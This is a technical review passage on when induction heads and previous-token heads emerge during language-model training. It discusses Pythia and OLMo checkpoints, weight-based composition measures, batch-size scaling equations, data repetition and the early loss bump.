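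Pythia 1B fits the same order. At step 512, L4H4, which later became its strongest induction head, had a selectivity of only 3.9, or about 1.5% of its attention. The model's previous-token head was already well into forming by then if it followed the same schedule as in the two smaller models. That schedule is an assumption, because no one has published both previous-token and induction scores for the same model at step 512 in enough detail to compare them. By step 1,000, the next public checkpoint, both kinds of head are strong.

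Training can strengthen a previous-token head before any induction head can read from it, perhaps because the head is already useful for prediction. It makes the second-to-last token available, and the last two tokens together predict the next one better than the last token does alone. None of these studies tested this explanation, but it fits earlier work, cited by Aoyama and colleagues, that found induction heads emerging after models had learned bigrams (which tokens tend to follow which).

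The induction head also has to read what the previous-token head writes, so having both heads is not enough. Each head has one matrix that determines what it writes into the residual stream and another that determines how it matches queries to keys. Li measured the connection from the weights, by calculating how strongly the first matrix of an earlier head overlaps with the second matrix of the induction head. A large overlap means that the earlier head writes in directions that affect where the induction head attends. Researchers call this K-composition because the earlier head's output enters through the keys.

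In the finished 410-million-parameter Pythia, the main previous-token head is L5H2. Li ranked all the earlier heads by their overlap with each of three induction heads:

| Induction head | Earlier heads it could read from | Rank of L5H2 |
|---|---|---|
| L8H6 | 128 | 1 |
| L10H9 | 160 | 1 |
| L11H14 | 176 | 1 |

The same head would be very unlikely to come first all three times by chance. During training, this overlap stayed at its random baseline for the first 0.5 billion tokens, then rose in the same window as induction. The connection therefore formed along with the two heads and was not already present in the initial weights.

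Li also tested whether the finished models depend on the connection. In each of three models, Li removed, one head at a time, the part of the head's attention that distinguishes a token before the current one from a token after it. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, removing this part from L5H2 did by far the most damage, raising the loss on repeated random sequences from 0.52 to 2.24 nats. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, removing it from the head with the highest previous-token score did the most damage, raising the loss from 0.56 to 1.11. For between 92% and 99% of the heads, the removal changed the loss by less than 0.01. It made almost no difference even for other strong previous-token heads, perhaps because the model has several and can do without most of them.

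One of Xu's results seems to contradict this order because its two milestones require different numbers of heads. In OLMo, Xu dates induction to 23 billion tokens and previous-token attention to 117 billion. The previous-token milestone requires 30 heads with a selectivity of at least 30, while the induction milestone requires three. One previous-token head can supply several induction heads with the information they need, so OLMo could easily have had a few previous-token heads from early on and reached 30 much later.

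Attention sinks seem to form later than induction heads. By Xu's criterion, Pythia 1B had no sinks at step 512, and 14 of its 128 heads were sinks at step 3,000. In OLMo, no head was a sink at 23 billion tokens, when three heads already passed the induction threshold. Sinks made up 7% of heads at 117 billion tokens and 70% at 264 billion. Induction heads therefore don't need attention sinks to form. Function-vector heads also form later than induction heads, at around step 16,000 in Pythia according to Yin and Steinhardt.

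### Can the weights show in advance which head it will be?

Li tried to pick out the future previous-token head from the weights at initialisation or shortly afterwards, before it began attending to the previous token, but this didn't work. It might have worked if those weights favoured a particular head.

The attempt relied on a pattern in the weights of finished models. Pythia's rotary position encoding turns parts of each query and key vector by an angle that depends on the token's position. As a result, the attention score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. One part of the head's weights affects tokens at distance d in the same way whether they come before or after. Another part makes the two directions differ:

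score at distance d − score at distance −d = the sum, over rotation speeds θ, of 2 × sin(d × θ) × (the directional part at that speed)

A previous-token head has to favour one direction, so it should have a large directional share. In finished models with rotary encoding, previous-token heads tend to have a larger directional share than other heads. Random weights give a share of 0.500.

Li wrote down the prediction to be tested before downloading any checkpoints. The question was whether the future previous-token head would stand out by its directional share before it began to attend to the previous token. Li identified the head from the final checkpoint of each model and then traced it back:

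| Checkpoint | Previous-token score | Where its directional share ranked among the model's heads |
|---|---|---|
| Step 512 | 0.37 | 3rd to 4th percentile |
| Step 1,000 | 0.95 | 90th to 99th percentile |

At step 512, the correct head ranked near the bottom by directional share in both models, even though it already put over a third of its attention on the preceding token. Attention patterns would have been a much better guide for finding it at that point. The head's directional share became distinctive only as its behaviour did, then rose slowly from 0.500 to 0.578 by the end of training.

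Li concludes that the function produces the pattern in the weights, and that the pattern does not signal the function in advance. The checkpoints can't show whether the pattern or the function changed first between steps 512 and 1,000. Li describes the checkpoints as half a doubling apart, but the public ones are almost a full doubling apart in this range. The result rests on one head in each of two models and on one family of measurements. Some other property of the early weights might still predict which head will perform the function.

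An experiment with small two-layer models supports Li's reading. Li trained them on a task that requires induction and penalised the directional part so heavily that it disappeared. The models still formed previous-token and induction heads and did the task as well as before, but they took about 1.4 times as long to form the heads. The directional part is evidently the easiest, but not the only, way to build a previous-token head with rotary encoding.

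### What changes in L4H4 before it does induction?

Xu found that the number of directions a head's outputs spread over changes before it becomes an induction head, although this change can't be used to predict which heads will become induction heads. Xu recorded what every head wrote at the second A in the same 2,000 test sequences used for selectivity. A head's outputs lie along a single direction if it writes almost the same vector every time, and spread over many if they depend on the tokens in the sequence.

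The participation ratio measures this variety. Put the 2,000 outputs in a matrix, find its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, and let pᵢ be the share of σᵢ² in the sum of all the squared singular values. Then:

participation ratio = exp(−the sum of pᵢ × ln pᵢ)

The result is the effective number of directions. It is 2 if two directions have equal shares, and about 1.4 if one has 90% and the other 10%. Each head in Pythia 1B has 256 dimensions, so the highest possible value is 256.

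This table gives Xu's measurements for L4H4, the strongest induction head in the finished model. The steps are calculated from the token counts, and the attention shares from the selectivities.

| Step | Tokens seen | Participation ratio | Induction selectivity | Approximate attention to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 million | 1.96 | 1.0 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 8.4 million | 1.96 | 1.0 | 0.4% |
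| 16 | 33.6 million | 1.32 | 1.0 | 0.4% |
| 64 | 134 million | 2.58 | 1.0 | 0.4% |
| 256 | 537 million | 27.35 | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 13.21 | 3.9 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 6.29 billion | 48.05 | 171.8 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 21.0 billion | 35.62 | 150.7 | 37% |
| 38,000 | 79.7 billion | 26.38 | 147.9 | 37% |
| 143,000 | 299.9 billion | 28.29 | 181.6 | 42% |

For the first 64 steps, L4H4 spreads its attention almost evenly. An average over 256 mostly random tokens is nearly the same for every sequence, so the head's outputs hardly vary. Between steps 64 and 256, the participation ratio increases tenfold. The head still isn't doing induction at step 256, when it gives the induction target only a fifth as much attention as it gives other positions on average. It has probably begun to concentrate on something else, such as the current token or its neighbours, so its output now depends on those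 tokens. The ratio halves by step 512, as the first trace of induction appears, and is much higher again at step 3,000.

Xu puts the rise in variety about 12 times earlier than induction, at 0.54 billion tokens compared with 6.3 billion. That ratio is probably too high, because 6.3 billion is the same upper limit as before. The ratio is at least two, since L4H4 was still far below the threshold at step 512. It is at most about four if L4H4 was the head with a selectivity of 125 at step 1,000, but Xu doesn't say which head that was.

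The same pattern appeared in all ten final induction heads that Xu sampled across the three models. Their outputs were already varied at or before the checkpoint where each head passed the induction threshold. The evidence from OLMoE is weak because several of its heads had formed before the first checkpoint. In previous-token heads, output variety and selectivity rose together on these checkpoints, so variety was not an early sign of selectivity.

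A high participation ratio doesn't mean that a head is about to do induction. L4H4 scored 27 at step 256, when it did no induction, and 28 at the end of training, when it did a lot. Heads in the first two layers and attention sinks can also rank above the induction heads when Xu sums the measure over the whole run. Xu therefore treats it as a general sign that a head has begun to specialise, and uses the head's attention to find out what it specialises in.

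### When does practice on one repeat help with another?

The studies so far follow individual heads. One could instead ask when the model starts to treat all repeated sequences as the same kind of problem. Before induction heads form, learning to continue one repeated sequence shouldn't help the model continue another that uses different tokens, but it should help once the model has a general rule for repeats.

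Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, measured this in the 14-million-parameter Pythia. They made many slightly altered copies of the weights at a checkpoint and recorded each copy's loss on a set of tokens. If the losses on two tokens rise and fall together across the copies, the model is using some of the same machinery for both, and training on one should help with the other. Their measure is the covariance of the two losses with its sign reversed:

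influence of token i on token j = −Cov(loss on i, loss on j)

A more negative value therefore means more mutual help.

They expected this influence to be strongest halfway through a phase change. Suppose that a share q of the altered copies has a working induction circuit and the rest do not. The difference between the two groups contributes

q × (1 − q) × (difference in loss on i) × (difference in loss on j)

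to the covariance. If the circuit lowers the loss on each token by 4 nats, this comes to 4 when half the copies have it, but only 0.76 when 5% or 95% do. When nearly all the copies agree, there is little variation left for the two losses to share.

In the public checkpoints, Lee and colleagues found that the influence between tokens in repeated patterns began to change at about step 128 (0.27 billion tokens) and peaked at about step 30,000 (63 billion tokens). The start fits poorly with the results of Tigges and colleagues, who saw induction heads emerge soon after 2 billion tokens, although Lee and colleagues take the two to match. Li's heads were also still behaving randomly at step 256. The peak fits the theory poorly too, because it came long after the phase change.

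The way Lee and colleagues chose tokens may explain the early start. They used ordinary text and counted a token as part of a repeated pattern if the same pair of tokens had occurred earlier in the passage. Many such pairs will be common ones like "of the", which a model can learn to predict without induction, so the model may only have been learning common pairs at step 128.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Lee and colleagues trained a new 14-million-parameter model, using a different data order and different hardware from the original run, and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. They tested it on random sequences, each written twice, with no tokens shared between sequences, so that the second halves had only repetition in common.

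This time, the influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose suddenly, peaked and then levelled off. The influence between first halves, or between a first half and a repeated one, showed no such change. This is good evidence that the model had learned a general rule for repeats rather than improving on each sequence separately. But the induction scores of the heads that later became induction heads started to rise just before the influence did, so the influence measure gave no early warning.

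Lee and colleagues then tested whether emphasizing repeated patterns in training could make induction heads form earlier. They trained a 3-million-parameter model for 15,000 steps and, in separate runs, gave tokens in repeated patterns four times the usual weight during a single 500-step window. All the runs started from the same parameters and used the same data in the same order. Without this extra weighting, induction heads formed at around step 7,000.

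| Start of the 500-step window | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| Earliest windows (from step 0 or 1,000) | Formed later, or never became stable |
| Step 2,000 | Formed at about the usual time |
| Step 4,000 or 5,000 | Formed sooner, in the fastest case by about step 5,000 |

Extra practice on repeats did harm when it came early, though it should have helped at any time if the heads simply needed a certain amount of it. Something else apparently had to be in place first. A previous-token head is the obvious candidate, but Lee and colleagues did not track when one formed. The early emphasis may also have led the model to memorise common pairs, which then interfered with learning the general rule. Each window had only one run, so some of the differences could also be due to chance.

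## What decides how early they form?

When induction heads form depends mainly on how much text the model processes in each training step. Aoyama and colleagues found that the number of sequences in a batch and the length of each sequence predict fairly well when the prefix-matching score starts to rise. The model's architecture also affects the timing. Repetition in the training text seems to have less effect on when induction heads form than on whether they form and how strong they become.

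### The equation

Let B be the number of sequences in a batch and C the context length, meaning the number of tokens in each sequence. Then:

steps to emergence = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Each step covers B × C tokens, so multiplying by B × C gives the date in tokens:

tokens to emergence = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000. With larger batches or longer contexts, induction heads form after fewer steps but more tokens, because doubling the text per step cuts the number of steps by less than half. Doubling the batch size cuts the steps by 23% and raises the tokens by 55%. Doubling the context length cuts the steps by 35% and raises the tokens by 30%.

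Pythia has a batch size of 1,024 and a context length of 2,048. Aoyama and colleagues don't print the resulting date, but it follows directly from their equation:

574,000 / (1,024^0.37 × 2,048^0.62) = 574,000 / (13.0 × 113) ≈ 390 steps

At 2,097,152 tokens a step, this equals the 0.82 billion tokens given earlier. With the unrounded coefficients, the predicted step is closer to 410. Both steps fall between the public checkpoints at steps 256 and 512, so nobody can check the prediction closely without retraining the model. The prediction may be slightly early, because L4H4 in Pythia 1B gave only about 1.5% of its attention to the induction target at step 512.

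### How well does it fit?

Aoyama and colleagues fitted the equation to 35 models by linear regression on the logarithms of the step counts and settings. They trained 29 of these on English web text (the CC100 collection) and added six Pythia models. In their smallest model, they varied the batch size from 4 to 512 at a context length of 1,024, and the context length from 4 to 2,048 at a batch size of 16. They left out the runs with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, which never formed induction heads.

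The fit covers a 140-fold range of model sizes and a 4,000-fold range of tokens per step. But Aoyama and colleagues mostly changed one setting at a time, so they had little data on whether the two effects multiply, as the equation assumes.

The predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986, but this is inflated because both counts include the known number of tokens per step. A harder test is to fit the equation to 28 of the models and predict the number of steps for the other seven. Over five such splits, the equation explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in step counts among the held-out models, which is still good for an equation with three fitted numbers.

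Model size had no significant effect (exponent −0.003, p = 0.97). The 95% confidence interval, −0.130 to 0.125, is consistent with an effect of at most about a factor of two between the smallest and largest models.

Aoyama and colleagues also repeated six of the configurations with two more random seeds. The dates hardly changed between seeds, and the equation fitted each seed's six runs well. They report the average dates as numbers that only make sense as base-10 logarithms of the step count. Converting them back allows a comparison with the equation:

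| Batch size | Context length | Observed steps | Predicted steps | Observed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,730 | 6,610 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,210 | 2,800 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,870 | 1,820 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 | 426 million |

The equation is off by more than half in the worst case, and it overestimates the benefit of putting more text into each step. Increasing the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens should have cut the number of steps by 35%, but it cut the number by only 11%. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 should have cut it by 40%, but the actual reduction was 16%. The benefit seems to run out as the amount of text per step grows, which an equation with fixed exponents can't represent.

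Each step adjusts the weights in a direction estimated from one batch, and a larger batch gives a less noisy estimate. The levelling-off may occur because, once the estimate is good enough, more text barely improves it and the model still needs a certain number of steps. Aoyama and colleagues make the same connection. They also found that forming induction heads in fewer steps doesn't always go with a better model. For a fixed total of 1 billion tokens, the final loss was lowest with 64 sequences per batch and rose again with larger batches, which leave the model fewer steps to learn in.

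### Moving the date by changing the batch size

The effect of batch size first appeared in a study that used language models to predict how long people spend reading each word. The Pythia models' predictions improve until about 2 billion tokens of training and then get worse. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, suspected that the phase change caused this reversal, rather than the number of tokens. The two coincide in Pythia, so they trained two-layer GPT-2 models with several batch sizes to separate the two effects.

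With four sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch, the phase change came at about 64 million tokens, roughly 30 times earlier than in Pythia. The match with human reading times peaked correspondingly earlier in three of the four datasets. Induction heads therefore take a "few billion tokens" to form in large models partly because those models train with very large batches.

Aoyama and Wilcox also prevented induction heads from forming by adding a penalty to the training loss for attending to the induction target in repeated random sequences. The best prefix-matching score stayed near zero through 10 billion tokens, and the in-context learning score was lower than in the normal model. Preventing the heads from forming had mixed effects on the match with human reading, and removing individual induction heads from trained models did not reliably improve it either. So the heads may not be causing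 the worse match, even though the timing of the two agrees closely.

Their dates are later than the equation's because the equation predicts when the score starts to rise, while they used the first checkpoint at which it passed a fixed threshold. For a batch size of 4 and a context length of 1,024, the equation gives 19 million tokens, and the score passed the threshold between the checkpoints at 32 and 64 million. For Pythia, the equation gives 0.82 billion, and the score passed the threshold between 1.07 and 2.10 billion. In both cases, the score passed the threshold at between 1.3 and 3.4 times the predicted number of tokens.

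### Why did the small models of Olsson and colleagues take longer?

The small models that Olsson and colleagues trained are a tougher test of the equation because they weren't used to fit it. Each training step covered about a million tokens in sequences of 8,192, so the batch size was about 128. With these settings, the equation gives step 360, or 0.37 billion tokens. Neither group has published this calculation either. Olsson and colleagues put the phase change at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens, and even the start of that range is nearly three times the predicted token count.

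Some of the gap probably comes from comparing the start of the rise with the whole phase change. In the models above, the score passed a threshold after 1.3 to 3.4 times as many tokens as the predicted start. The same ratios would put the crossing here at 0.5 to 1.3 billion tokens.

The learning rate, which sets how large an adjustment each step makes, may matter as much. Olsson and colleagues raised it gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, so at 0.37 billion tokens it would have been at about a quarter of its full value if the increase was linear. Aoyama and colleagues finished this warm-up in the first 10 million tokens. If progress depends on the sum of the learning rates over all the steps so far, Olsson and colleagues' small models would have needed about 1.1 billion tokens to get as far as they would have in 0.37 billion at the full rate. Olsson and colleagues did not think that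 a scheduled change caused the phase change, but they note that the warm-up overlaps with the phase change in these models.

The context length is also four times the longest one in the fit. If contexts beyond 1,024 tokens save no further steps, the small models should need about 970 steps (1.0 billion tokens), the same number of steps as the run in the table with a batch size of 128.

Any one of these three explanations could bring the prediction close to the observed window, so we can't tell from the gap which is right. The data and tokenizer also differed, since Olsson and colleagues used a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens instead of 50,257, and about a tenth of their text was Python code. These differences seem less likely to explain a factor of three, because the models they trained only on books went through the phase change in the same way.

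### Does a longer context help or get in the way?

In Aoyama and colleagues' runs, a longer context meant that induction heads formed in fewer steps. Two studies of simpler tasks found the opposite.

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies how a model learns to attend to the one position that matters. In the paper's simplest task, the model reads T random vectors and has to apply a fixed linear transformation to the last one. Before training, it attends equally to all of them, so the last vector gets only 1/T of its attention. Attending more to that vector doesn't noticeably lower the loss until the model has learned something about the transformation from this weak signal. Better attention then makes the transformation easier to learn, which in turn improves the attention, and the loss suddenly falls.

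They measured how long the loss stayed flat before this fall:

length of the plateau = 1.51 × T^0.99 × d^0.49 / r^0.99

Here d is the number of dimensions in each vector and r is how many times the relevant vector appears in the sequence. Doubling the sequence length T almost exactly doubles the wait, and doubling the number of repeats halves it. Both effects were weaker in a two-layer transformer trained on a more realistic version of the task, with exponents of 0.80 for T and −0.80 for r. Zucchet and colleagues also tested a recall task that an induction head can solve, and found that learning took longer when the context held more pairs or the vocabulary was larger.

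Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found an even stronger effect. Their model reads N item-label pairs and has to give the label for one of the items. They reduced a two-layer transformer to the three parameters it needs for induction and proved that the time the induction head takes to form grows with the square of N. It grows this fast because both layers start with their attention spread out. The first layer passes on only a faint trace of the right item, and the second gives the right label only a small share of its attention. Each of these weakens the learning signal by a factor of about N.

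In their model, attention to the preceding item develops last, after the model has learned to output labels and match items. Li saw the reverse in Pythia, where attention to the preceding token jumped first. Such attention has no other use in the toy task, but it may have other uses in ordinary text.

Aoyama and colleagues reply that a longer context has three effects in ordinary language modelling. It puts more tokens into each training step, includes more repeated pairs, and makes the right token harder to find among the others. They think the first two effects dominated in their runs, while the recall task isolates the third.

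This is convincing because the simple tasks leave out most of the benefit of a longer context. Muşat and colleagues compute the loss only for the final answer, so extra pairs add distractors but no predictions to learn from. A language model makes a prediction at every position, so each added token gives it another prediction to learn from. The formula for the plateau also depends on T divided by r, so if a context twice as long contains twice as many useful repeats, the two effects cancel.

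In a set of runs with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that induction heads form later at the longest contexts. They suggest that the first two effects level off, leaving the harder search to dominate, but say they haven't established this. If they are right, the equation would predict formation too early for models with very long contexts.

The disagreement is also only about steps. Measured in tokens, induction heads formed later with longer contexts in Aoyama and colleagues' own runs.

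### How much does the text have to repeat itself?

Longer contexts contain more repetition, so Aoyama and colleagues tested the effects of context length and repetition separately. They cut ordinary text into chunks of equal length and chose which ones to train on, changing the share of chunks that contained a repeated pair of tokens. With more repetition, the prefix-matching score rose faster and ended higher. When only 30% of the chunks contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

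Among the runs that formed induction heads, those with more repetition tended to form them earlier, but there were only a few runs and the trend was not statistically significant (rank correlation −0.64, p = 0.12). The safer conclusion is that repetition clearly affects how strong the heads become, while any effect on when they form is too small or too irregular for this experiment to detect.

A lack of repetition probably also explains why no induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. In the web text, over 95% of chunks that short contained no repeated pair. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum reported that models easily learned induction on artificial data with a context of four tokens. He argued that the minimum context length depends on how useful induction is for the data, rather than on the model.

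Aoyama and colleagues then separated two aspects of repetition:

frequency = the share of tokens that have already appeared in the context

reliability = the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before

In the sequence "A B C D E F A B E F", the last four of the ten tokens have appeared before, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, the second A and the second E, are followed by the same token as the first time, so the reliability is 0.5.

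To control both, Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text, choosing each token according to how often it follows the previous one in real web text. They trained 60 models, each on a different combination of frequency and reliability. Induction heads formed only above a boundary, where the best head reaches a prefix-matching score of about 0.5:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

| Frequency | Reliability at the boundary |
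|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.05 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 |

Reliability matters more than frequency. Induction heads form when frequency is 0.1 and reliability is 0.9, but not when the two values are swapped, even though repeated pairs complete at 9% of positions in both cases. With a reliability of 0.1, a head that predicted repeats would be wrong nine times out of ten, so the model would gain little from it.

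The boundary does not carry over directly to real text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, 1,024-token sequences have an average frequency of 0.46 and an average reliability of 0.14. The formula requires a reliability of about 0.21 for induction heads to form at that frequency, yet they form readily on this text. The averages probably obscure the repetitions that matter for forming these heads. In a real document, a surname may nearly always follow the same first name, while the word after "the" changes almost every time. In the artificial text, every repeated token was equally likely to have the same continuation as before. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether that is a fair model of language.

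The Pile, Pythia's training data, is much more repetitive than the web text. With the Llama 3 tokenizer and sequences of 2,048 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues measured a reliability of 0.48 for the Pile and 0.15 for the web text. One equation still fits models trained on either dataset, which is some evidence that repetition has only a limited effect on when induction heads form.

### What else does the text need?

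In a last set of experiments, Aoyama and colleagues generated text from scratch to find out which other properties matter. They varied three of them:

- whether the next token depends on the current one at all
- whether tokens fall into categories with similar continuations, as nouns or verbs do
- whether all tokens are about equally common or a few are much more common than the rest

No combination of properties produced induction heads when frequency and reliability were both 0.1. When both were 0.9, induction heads formed whenever the next token depended on the current one, whether or not the text had categories or a Zipfian distribution of word frequencies (typical of natural language, with a word's frequency inversely proportional to its rank). Categories and the Zipfian distribution mattered only near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, where induction heads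 formed only in text that had all three properties.

These results depend on the measure. When each token was independent of the one before, apart from the imposed repeats, no head scored well on prefix matching, even in the most repetitive text. But logit attribution was high and the models could continue repeated sequences, so they may be doing induction in a way that the prefix-matching score doesn't detect. Models may therefore need dependence between neighbouring tokens to form the usual kind of induction head, but not to do induction.

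These experiments tested only whether induction heads form, not when. They used a smaller vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, which by itself would probably change when the heads form.

### Changing the architecture

The equation doesn't include the model's design, which can also affect when induction heads form. The clearest case is the "smeared key" experiment of Olsson and colleagues, described earlier, which built into the model the one-place shift that induction needs.

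The altered models had the same proportions and training as the ordinary small ones, so the equation would predict the same timing for both, but in-context learning improved earlier than usual in the altered two-layer model. Learning to make the shift therefore seems to account for part of the usual delay. Li's experiment also suggests this, since penalising the easiest way to build a previous-token head made induction take about 1.4 times as long.

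Olsson and colleagues trained smeared-key models with only one or two layers and consider the experiment weak evidence about large models. A large model has many more heads that could learn the shift, so building it in might save less time.

The training method also matters. When Zucchet and colleagues replaced Adam, the standard optimizer for transformers, with plain stochastic gradient descent, their model took much longer to learn where to attend. The constant e^13.26 is therefore specific to transformers with the usual design and roughly the usual training.

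## What does the bump in the loss look like in large models?

The loss bump is a short stretch early in training when the loss falls faster than it did just before. Olsson and colleagues saw it clearly in small models, for which they saved frequent snapshots, but they had too few snapshots of their larger models to show its shape. Later studies of Pythia track attention heads, benchmark answers or word predictions through the same period, but they don't establish whether the average loss has a bump.

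### What counts as a bump

Despite the name, the loss doesn't have to rise. It normally falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly, which makes the curve convex. Olsson and colleagues report that the phase change is the only part of training where the curve isn't convex. These invented losses show the difference:

| Tokens seen (billions) | Smooth run | Drop since last row | Run with a bump | Drop since last row |
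|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.00 | | 5.00 | |
| 1.0 | 4.60 | 0.40 | 4.60 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 4.35 | 0.25 | 4.35 | 0.25 |
| 2.0 | 4.20 | 0.15 | 3.95 | 0.40 |
| 2.5 | 4.10 | 0.10 | 3.85 | 0.10 |

One-layer models, which don't form induction heads, have no bump. Among the small models, deeper models have about the same average loss as one-layer models until the bump, when their loss curves first separate.

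The training loss averages over so many tokens that most new abilities barely affect it. Olsson and colleagues give the example of arithmetic, which would have a microscopic effect on the curve. They infer from the visible bump that many of the model's predictions change.

They also checked this without averaging the losses. For each snapshot, they recorded the loss on 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, and used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which these sets of losses varied most. When the snapshots are plotted along those two directions, the paths of models with more than one layer turn abruptly during the phase change, but the one-layer model's path doesn't.

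### How much is a quarter of a nat?

During the phase change, the in-context learning score (the loss at token 50 minus the loss at token 500) rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, a jump of at least 0.25. A difference in loss corresponds to a ratio of probabilities:

ratio of typical probabilities = e^(difference in loss)

The typical probability here is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens. Before the phase change, it was at most 16% higher at token 500 than at token 50, and afterwards it was about 49% higher. If the typical probability at token 50 had stayed the same, the one at token 500 would have risen by about 28%, for example from 10% to 12.8%.

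The real jump may be slightly larger. Olsson and colleagues also report that over 75% of the final in-context learning forms in this window, which would mean a starting score below 0.1 and a jump of more than 0.3.

The improvement needn't be spread evenly over the tokens. Suppose one late token in ten repeats something earlier, and its probability rises from 2% to 25%. Its loss falls by 2.5 nats, which lowers the average by 0.25 even if the loss on the other nine stays the same.

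Before the phase change, the loss largely stopped improving after about token 50 of a text. Afterwards it kept falling further into the text, so the effect on the average loss should depend on how long the texts are. For a rough estimate, assume that the extra improvement starts at token 50, grows with the logarithm of the position and reaches 0.25 nats at token 500. For a text of C tokens:

average improvement = (0.25 / ln 10) × (ln(C / 50) − 1 + 50 / C)

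| Text length | Where it applies | Average improvement (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | The texts on which Olsson and colleagues measured losses | 0.15 |
| 2,048 | Pythia's context | 0.30 |
| 8,192 | The context of the models that Olsson and colleagues trained | 0.45 |

We would therefore expect a bump of about 0.3 nats in Pythia. Its size should be similar in large and small models, because the score after the jump was nearly the same in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage in the first ten tokens, which the score does not include.

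### Why some predictions get worse

In the *Harry Potter* passage described earlier, Olsson and colleagues found that most of the changes during the phase change involved repeated tokens. The model got better at completing "The Dursleys" and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", where it now predicted "Dursley" after "Mrs".

A wrong guess of this kind costs less than a correct one gains. Suppose that an induction head raises the probability of the repeated continuation from 2% to 25% and shrinks the probability of every other token in proportion:

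- If the text does repeat, the loss falls by ln(0.25 / 0.02) = 2.53 nats.
- If it doesn't, the loss rises by ln(0.98 / 0.75) = 0.27 nats.

Copying then lowers the average loss if it is right more than about 10% of the time. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, a repeated token is followed by the same token as before about 14% of the time. This head would therefore lower the loss by about 0.12 nats per repeated token, even though most of its guesses would be wrong.

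Olsson and colleagues point out that one passage of *Harry Potter* is only anecdotal evidence. For a broader test, they removed one head at a time from their small models and recorded how the loss on each token changed. They then measured how closely these changes corresponded to the changes in each token's loss over the phase change. A head stands out if removing it reverses the phase change's effect on the loss, token by token.

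These ablations suggested that induction heads caused the phase change in the small attention-only models. But the six-layer attention-only model has a head that developed in the second half of training and isn't an induction head, yet removing it had much the same effect as reversing the phase change. In the four-layer model that also has MLP layers, which process each position separately, no heads stood out as sharply as in the other models.

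### How well could they see it in the full-scale models?

The small models had 200 evenly spaced snapshots, but the full-scale models had only 14 or 15, each taken after twice as many steps as the last. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the shape of the full-scale models' curves harder to judge.

The difficulty is greater than the number of snapshots suggests. With snapshots after t, 2t and 4t tokens, the second interval is twice as long as the first, so a larger drop in the second interval is not enough to show a bump. The average slope gets steeper only if

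L(2t) − L(4t) > 2 × (L(t) − L(2t))

where L is the loss. Suppose the loss would have fallen by 0.2 nats in each interval without induction heads, and the heads add 0.3 in the second. The total of 0.5 is more than twice 0.2, so the bump shows. If the loss would have fallen by 0.4 in each interval anyway, the total is 0.7, which is less than twice 0.4, and the same bump disappears. It also disappears in the first case if the phase change straddles the middle snapshot, because each interval then gets part of the extra drop.

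For the full-scale models, most of the plots also use a logarithmic scale for tokens. On that scale, a curve bends downwards whenever one doubling of the tokens lowers the loss more than the previous doubling did. This takes a much smaller change than a downward bend on an ordinary scale, and it happens even in a smooth run at the very start, when the first few doublings cover only a handful of steps. A bend on a logarithmic plot is therefore weaker evidence.

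The jump in the in-context learning score is easier to establish because the score compares two positions in the same snapshot, so one snapshot before the phase change and one after are enough. The jump is good evidence that the full-scale models went through the same kind of change as the small ones, even though the snapshots show little about how the average loss fell in between. Xu overlooks this evidence when describing the original study as limited to models of up to 100 million parameters.

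### Do small and large models change places?

Olsson and colleagues also compared how steeply the loss was falling in models of different sizes, measured in nats per unit of log tokens. The ranking of the models by steepness reversed at about the time of the phase change.

It is unclear whether small models improve faster than large ones before the phase change or after it, because the paper's description of the reversal contradicts itself. According to one sentence, small models improve more slowly before the phase change and faster after it. The next sentence describes it as unsurprising that small models learn faster early in training.

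Later work gives some support to the second version. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found that the loss abruptly starts to fall more slowly early in training. Larger models reach a lower loss before this slowdown and improve faster after it.

But Mircea and colleagues measured the proportional fall in the loss, which can rank models differently from the fall in nats. For example, a large model whose loss falls 4% from 3.0 nats improves by 0.12 nats, while a small model whose loss falls only 3.5% from 4.0 nats improves by 0.14.

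The slowdown also differs from the bump, since a curve that suddenly flattens is still convex. Mircea and colleagues attribute the slowdown to conflict between training examples, where a change that improves the model on some examples makes it worse on others. The "Mrs Potter" error is a conflict of this kind, but that is no reason to think that induction heads cause the slowdown.

Even if the direction were clear, the reversal in the full-scale models could be dated only to within about a factor of two, because the snapshots are spaced at doubling intervals. Many things change over that much early training, so the coincidence in timing is weak evidence that induction heads cause the reversal.

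### Could something else have caused the bump?

In the small models that Olsson and colleagues trained, the learning-rate warm-up overlapped with the phase change. A rising learning rate could make the loss fall faster even without induction heads.

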